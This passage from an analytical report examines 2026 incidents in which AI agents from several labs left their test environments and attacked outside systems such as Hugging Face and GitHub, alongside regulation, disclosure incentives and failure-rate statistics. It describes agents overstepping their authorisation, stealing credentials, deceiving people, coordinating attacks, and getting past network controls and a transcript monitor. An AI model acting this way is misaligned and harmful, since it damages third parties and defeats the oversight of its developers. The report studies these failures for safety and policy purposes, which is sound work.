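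Bot Mutiny notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies at about the same time. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic legally enforceable civil investigative demands for documents about safety incidents. The FTC's power over unfair and deceptive business practices has no exemption for research and applies even without a catastrophe. However, the agency exists to protect consumers, and the known victims of these incidents were mostly other companies and software developers. The FTC may therefore find it easier to examine what the companies told customers about safety than how they ran their tests.

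A legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI in San Francisco, arguing that the Hugging Face break-in was illegal under California's law against computer crime. OpenAI says the case has no merit at all. Computer crime laws generally apply to someone who knowingly enters a computer without permission. Some of the agents wrote that they lacked authorisation, but OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. The court may have to decide whether an agent's reasoning can count as its developer's knowledge, a question that none of the reporting rules address.

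### An international body and the Manchester Compact

European governments have also pushed for international rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway led an initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety, and that the EU supports it. Virkkunen cited the summer's incidents when promising to keep seeking an agreement. The United States opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation, and President Trump has called the idea that AI threatens human existence a "hoax".

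On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The proposed compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, so developers in Britain may not face a legal duty to disclose incidents for some time.

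The compact would need American support to cover the companies behind most of the 2026 disclosures. It would also have to define an incident, and a threshold as high as California's would exclude every case published in 2026. A duty that falls only on developers would also pose a difficulty for AISI's own government, because it would not require a state body to report what happens in its tests, as AISI did voluntarily.

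### How public databases recorded the cases

Two public databases record AI incidents without relying on a legal definition. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news stories and sorts them into incidents, where an AI system has caused harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The monitor's summaries and explanations are AI-generated and do not represent the OECD's official views.

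The OECD's monitor has classified the same events in incompatible ways. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classifies the break-in as an incident that disrupted critical infrastructure. A week later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) added four more platforms and the theft of data, although the first entry said no customer data was stolen. But OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* labels OpenAI's escapes a hazard with no realised harm. It also says no agents left OpenAI's network, though the same summary mentions breaches at Hugging Face and Modal.

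Another hazard entry, OECD's *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments* (2026), records only warnings from European officials about earlier events. Anyone counting entries could therefore count the break-in several times, sometimes as harm and sometimes as possible harm. The reference to critical infrastructure also doesn't show whether the break-in meets the EU's legal test, which requires serious and irreversible disruption.

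The AI Incident Database relies on human editors and links each entry to its sources. Its entry on AISI's test, *Incident 1633*, correctly divides the 19 unsanctioned actions between the two models but dates their start to 26 July, a day later than AISI does. It also lists software developers and GitHub users as harmed parties, although according to its description nobody identified any real-world harm. The form seems to require a victim, and people whom an agent tried to deceive are hard to classify as either harmed or unharmed.

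Such databases help people find cases and compare accounts of them, but they contain only public information. Neither could have included a confirmed account of Gemini's intrusions before Google acknowledged them in September.

### Penalties and candour

Penalties may discourage companies from looking for incidents or admitting to them. The Commission's planned investigations concern OpenAI and Anthropic, which have published the most about their own agents. Reports of those plans do not mention Google, which confirmed its intrusions only when a newspaper was reporting on them. Anthropic found its intrusions by searching old records, which nobody had required it to do, and lawyers might now advise other companies against similar searches.

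The problem with voluntary disclosure is that companies choose what to disclose. Google saw no need to publish its case, outside researchers revealed the one at RubyGems, and OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face left out the earlier compromise of the same package server. Küsters credits the companies for their openness but calls it "a weak foundation for a security regime".

The two concerns pull against each other less than they seem to, because a regulator can punish the incident and its concealment separately. Suppose that an incident costs a company $P$ in fines and lawsuits once it becomes known, that hiding it would add a penalty $C$, and that outsiders have a probability $q$ of discovering a hidden incident. If the company cares only about these costs, it will report when $P < q(P + C)$, which rearranges to

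$$C > P\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

If outsiders would discover one hidden incident in five, the penalty for concealment has to be more than four times the cost of the incident itself to deter it. Intrusions can be very hard to discover from outside, and at least two of Anthropic's victims had not noticed theirs. The Act makes such a large gap between penalties hard to achieve, because it caps fines at 3% of turnover both for failing to report and for failing to manage risk. The Commission could still create a gap by fining companies lightly for what they report promptly. It can also raise the chance of discovery, $q$, by protecting whistleblowers, since employees are often the only people who know.

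The Code's statement that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing helps only a little, because the Commission can still open an investigation based on one. Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in ordinary service. They investigate to prevent the next accident, and other bodies decide who is to blame. An AI equivalent would need the power to obtain transcripts and interview staff. METR has so far had such access only when a company agreed to it.

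California has partly adopted another compromise, confidential reporting. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries. This gives companies less reason to fear embarrassment. But a summary would help outside researchers much less than OpenAI's technical report or Anthropic's transcripts, which let them dispute the companies' explanations.

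There is little sign so far that the threat of fines has stopped the two companies from publishing disclosures. OpenAI published its technical report, and Anthropic disclosed its fourth incident, after the Commission's powers took effect in August. Anthropic published its analysis of AISI's test nine days after the press reported the EU's questions. But all three disclosures concerned events that were already public or under outside investigation, so they give little indication of what a company would do with an incident that nobody else knew about.

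## What the cases share and where they differ

The incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI disclosed in the summer of 2026 all happened during hacking exercises that ran without some of the usual safeguards. The accounts otherwise describe very different set-ups.

| | OpenAI at Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to outside systems | Unknown flaws in a package server | A connection left open by mistake | Internet access that AISI had granted |
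| Agents involved | About 1,200 on the message board, about 700 in the attack | One per run, in seven runs | One per run, in ten runs, but some reused what an earlier agent had left |
| Safeguards off | Cyber classifiers, product system prompts and action review; fewer refusals | Cyber classifiers and the monitoring used for public models | Cyber classifiers |
| Limits in the prompt | One specified flaw per agent | None, and a false statement that there was no internet access | Networks in and out of scope, but no rules for using the internet |
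| Was the task solvable? | Often not, or not by any known route | Not once the target became unreachable (two incidents); unclear in the other two | In some runs; in others the instructions ruled out the solution |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, searching old records | AISI's security monitoring, or possibly an outside developer |
| Time until the operator knew | Nine days after the break-in | About three months for the earliest July case, seven for the January one | Three days |
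| Known harm | Loss of control of production servers; stolen credentials, code and benchmark data | Stolen credentials and personal data, a deleted account, malicious code on 15 machines | None lasting; brief access to one person's isolated test environment |
| Outside investigation | METR and Redwood Research, on about a week of agent behaviour | METR, with no report by late November | METR, with no report by early December |

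### Blocked tasks

Many of the agents went beyond what they were allowed to do after failing to finish their task in the intended way. Mythos 5's publication of a malicious package may be an exception. Anthropic does not know whether this was the intended solution to the exercise, but thinks it plausible. If so, the model was following the designers' plan, but on the real internet instead of within the exercise.

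The hacking assignment may matter less than the table suggests. Anthropic first searched only its cyber tests, so it could only have found incidents there. Its later search of 481 million transcripts covered many other kinds of work and found nothing else as serious, which supports its belief that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. OpenAI's records are less reassuring. Its agents first attacked the package server during a spreadsheet task, and the message board began with a search for a missing protein file. In both cases the agent lacked a file it needed and had not been asked to hack anything.

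### One agent or many

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack the first known case of an "automated agent collective" acting offensively without authorisation. At Anthropic, by contrast, each of the four Opus 4.7 runs found the same real company independently. AISI's case falls between these two, because later agents could pick up accounts and files that an earlier agent had left on GitHub.

Sharing discoveries can greatly increase the number of agents that get into an outside system. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way in. If they work alone, one will get in on average. If they share every discovery and all use it, there is about a 63% chance that at least one finds a way in and all 1,000 get in, so the average rises to about 630. These numbers are invented, and real agents don't all join in, but at Hugging Face over 90% of those active on the board during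 the main wave did.

Cooperation also made OpenAI's agents easier to notice. Their traffic brought down the package server on 4 July and led responders to the compromise. Anthropic's lone agents caused no such disruption, and their intrusions went undetected for much longer.

### What the rates measure

In Anthropic's first search, six of 141,006 runs involved a break-in, or about 4 in 100,000. AISI found unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of its 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. A Wilson interval shows how much chance could have affected such counts. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ runs, the 95% interval is

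$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

| Test | Runs with an incident | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first search | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004% | 0.002–0.009% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11–35% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| AISI, five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0–8% |

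The last row provides little evidence about any one of the five models. A model with nine clean runs could still have a true rate of up to about 30%, which is higher than the rate AISI observed for Mythos 5.

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but these were not. Four of Anthropic's six runs used the same scenario. In AISI's test, some of the nine Mythos 5 runs might have stayed within bounds if an earlier agent had not left accounts and instructions behind. If that was true of five of them, the remaining four would give a rate of 9%, with an interval of about 4–22%, and the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be due to chance. Sol's result is affected too, because one of its two unsanctioned actions reused an access token that another developer's agent had exposed.

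Comparing AISI's rates with Anthropic's is harder still, because the tasks, the internet access and the kinds of action counted all differed.

Anthropic's fourth incident shows how much the calculated failure rate depends on which records are counted. It brought the total to seven runs, but the seventh came from outside the original 141,006 records. Dividing seven by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search gives about 1.5 in 100 million. That is almost 3,000 times lower than the original rate of six in 141,006, although the models had not changed.

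The rate of participation in the Hugging Face attack also varies widely depending on which agents are counted. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that began on 8 July. If that means between 20,000 and 100,000, the roughly 700 attackers were 0.7% to 3.5% of all agents, but about 58% of those that used the message board. The first figure depends heavily on how many agents found the board, while the second comes closer to measuring how willing agents were to attack when they had the opportunity.

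To compare models fairly, a tester would have to give each the same task and the same access, and keep the runs separate. The simulated scenarios that AISI and Anthropic built after the incidents come much closer to these conditions than the incidents do, but the models may recognise that the scenarios are simulated.

### Security failures, alignment failures or both

Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, described the Hugging Face break-in as more a story about containment than about an attacker. He argued that 30-year-old security basics still determine the outcome, and he drew the same lessons from Anthropic's disclosure.

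Much of the evidence supports him. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. At OpenAI, agents had a shared login to the package server. On 19 July they took control of an underlying machine by adapting a published exploit for a recent Linux flaw. Installing updates promptly might have prevented this. There is also a practical argument for treating the incidents as security failures. A hacking test deliberately creates an attacker, so it needs containment that works however the model behaves, just as a laboratory does when it studies live malware. Engineers can also check whether a cable is unplugged far more reliably than they can predict what a model will do.

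This explains how the agents reached outsiders but not why they attacked them. It is also less useful for agents that need internet access to do their jobs. A capable agent may also find a way round controls. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked an agent that was trying to get online, and the agent then got out through the package server.

The best evidence for an alignment failure comes from keeping the situation the same and changing the model. Anthropic took the records of three incidents, stopped each just before a harmful step, and had nine models choose the next action. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its malicious package, Mythos 5 held back only about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85%, and Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 every time. All the models had the same open connection and lacked the same safeguards, so the difference must come from the models.

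The comparison probably exaggerates how unusual the original models were. Anthropic chose these moments because a particular model had misbehaved there, so that model was likely to do badly on its own record. A model may also continue its own reasoning more readily than another model's. Newer models did not always do better. On the research model's record, Opus 5 almost never refrained from misbehaving, while the older Opus 4.6 refrained in about 85% of replays. The replays covered a single turn, so they do not show what a model would have done over a whole run.

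Both companies now accept both explanations. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Its August summary described the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Anthropic calls the configuration error the "proximate cause" of its incidents, but says that the error exposed a second failure, in the models' behaviour. Accepting both explanations is the most convincing reading, because a closed connection or a more restrained model could each have prevented the intrusions. Showing that one of these safeguards would have been enough does not rule out the lack of the other as a cause.

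Alignment and security failures can also make each other worse. In an Anthropic test, a monitor that reads transcripts after a run flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the actions and their results. The model's biased reasoning about a simulation had misled the monitor, so an alignment failure had weakened a security control. At OpenAI, a security failure may have worsened alignment by letting agents in training learn to use the message board that the company had left open.

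A third explanation is that the instructions were at fault. AISI published the exact prompt for its test, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done. After reading it, Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, concluded that the models had broken no rules but had found loopholes, like a genie granting a wish. A commenter on his post quoted a line from the prompt, "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". An agent with that instruction, open internet access and no rule against deceiving people could go wrong in many ways.

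Schneier's reading fits AISI's test better than OpenAI's, where the agents acknowledged that they were exceeding their authorisation. But in several AISI runs, Mythos 5 attacked a network that its instructions had put off limits. When AISI later replayed the GitHub attack with better information, the model often wrote that the attack was out of scope and carried on. It had understood the purpose of the instructions, so better wording alone would not have been enough. Alignment researchers also count following the letter of an instruction against its evident purpose as a form of misalignment, so a loophole in the instructions does not rule out misalignment.

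How a company labels an incident affects what it does next. A company that treats the incident purely as a security failure may repair the environment and keep using the same model, as OpenAI did when it restarted its tests on 7 July. If the company sees only misalignment, it may spend months on training while a connection stays open.

### How the cases came to light

Most of the known cases trace to a single detection. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face noticed an intrusion and disclosed it without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI's announcement then prompted Anthropic's search, which led Anthropic to alert Irregular. Irregular told OpenAI about a further case, and the intrusions by Meta's and Google's models turned out to share the same cause.

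This helps explain why so many disclosures came within a few weeks. The intrusions were more spread out, with one in January, others in April and May, and the Hugging Face attack in July. Much of what changed that summer was that developers started looking for intrusions, so the publication dates make it look like a sudden outbreak. More capable models may also have made intrusions more common, but the disclosure dates are poor evidence of that.

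AISI's case is the exception, because its own monitoring detected the incident, through the agent's use of Tor. Even there, an outsider may have noticed the problem first. A diagram from the technical report, which Willison reproduced, shows a developer publicly warning, while the agent was still working, that the proposed code contained malware.

The known cases are probably not typical of all intrusions. Hugging Face had an automated system for sorting security signals, and the attack on it involved thousands of actions. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. A quiet intrusion into a small company's website could easily go undetected unless the AI developer keeps its records and searches them.

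In July Anthropic encouraged other laboratories to do similar reviews. A developer that has published nothing since then may have searched and found nothing, never searched, or kept its findings private. Google knew about Gemini's intrusions for about seven weeks before it confirmed them.

A developer's silence about incidents is more reassuring the more likely it would have been to find and publish one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer has had an incident. If it would have found and published the incident 90% of the time, silence lowers that chance to about 9%. If it would have done so only 20% of the time, silence lowers the chance only to about 44%.

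Of the four laboratories with incidents in Irregular's tests, OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs on their own initiative, while Meta and Google confirmed theirs only after or alongside press reports. Two out of four is a rough estimate of how often laboratories disclose incidents voluntarily, and it is probably too high because any laboratory that has kept an incident secret is missing from the count. If a developer has reported no incidents and has not described searching for them, its silence is therefore weak evidence that its agents stayed within bounds.

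### Whether disclosure is marketing

A candid report of a hacking incident can advertise both the model's power and its maker's honesty. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* mentions the suspicion of a publicity stunt, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* spells it out. Anthropic stressed that its models had not tried to escape and that its newest one had stopped on its own, which Constellation Research reads as a hint to buy the latest model. One of the firm's analysts, Esteban Kolsky, thought Anthropic's post sounded like a contest with OpenAI. Another, Chirag Mehta, summed up its message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3."

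Anthropic presented its findings in a flattering way. Its July post ended with a list of contrasts with OpenAI that prominently featured the newest model's decision to stop. But the post did not make Claude look skilled at hacking, since Anthropic wrote that the models had used basic techniques and had not found or exploited any complex flaw.

Anthropic's follow-up six weeks later is harder to explain as marketing. The company withdrew its most favourable explanation, wrote that the newest model's decision to stop may have been lucky, and admitted that leaving some alignment training out of Mythos 5 had been a mistake. A company that wanted only good publicity could have left the July account as it was, although METR's forthcoming investigation gave Anthropic a reason to correct the record before someone else did.

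The suspicion is even weaker for AISI, which has no model to sell, and for Hugging Face, which reported an attack on its own servers. Outsiders' records also confirm several of the incidents. Hugging Face had its own logs of the break-in, and GitHub confirmed that AISI's agents had broken its rules. But companies had much more freedom to choose what to emphasise and how to explain the behaviour.

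The companies may also have had motives other than sales. Anthropic says it supports a coordinated slowdown in AI development partly because alignment is difficult to test, a difficulty its incidents illustrate. A commenter on Schneier's post argued that talk of "runaway AI" helps large companies avoid blame for what their systems do, which is nearly the opposite of the marketing accusation. Either motive could affect how a company describes an incident, but neither would mean that the incident didn't happen.

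Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, does not fault a company for changing its story if it dates the correction so that readers can see what it knew and when. Anthropic's September post meets this standard because it quotes the July diagnosis and explains what was wrong with it. OpenAI also dated its updates, but a dated update can still leave out something important. Dubach notes that OpenAI said Astra was not involved in the incident, but the company did not disclose until late August that a related model had attacked the company's own systems.
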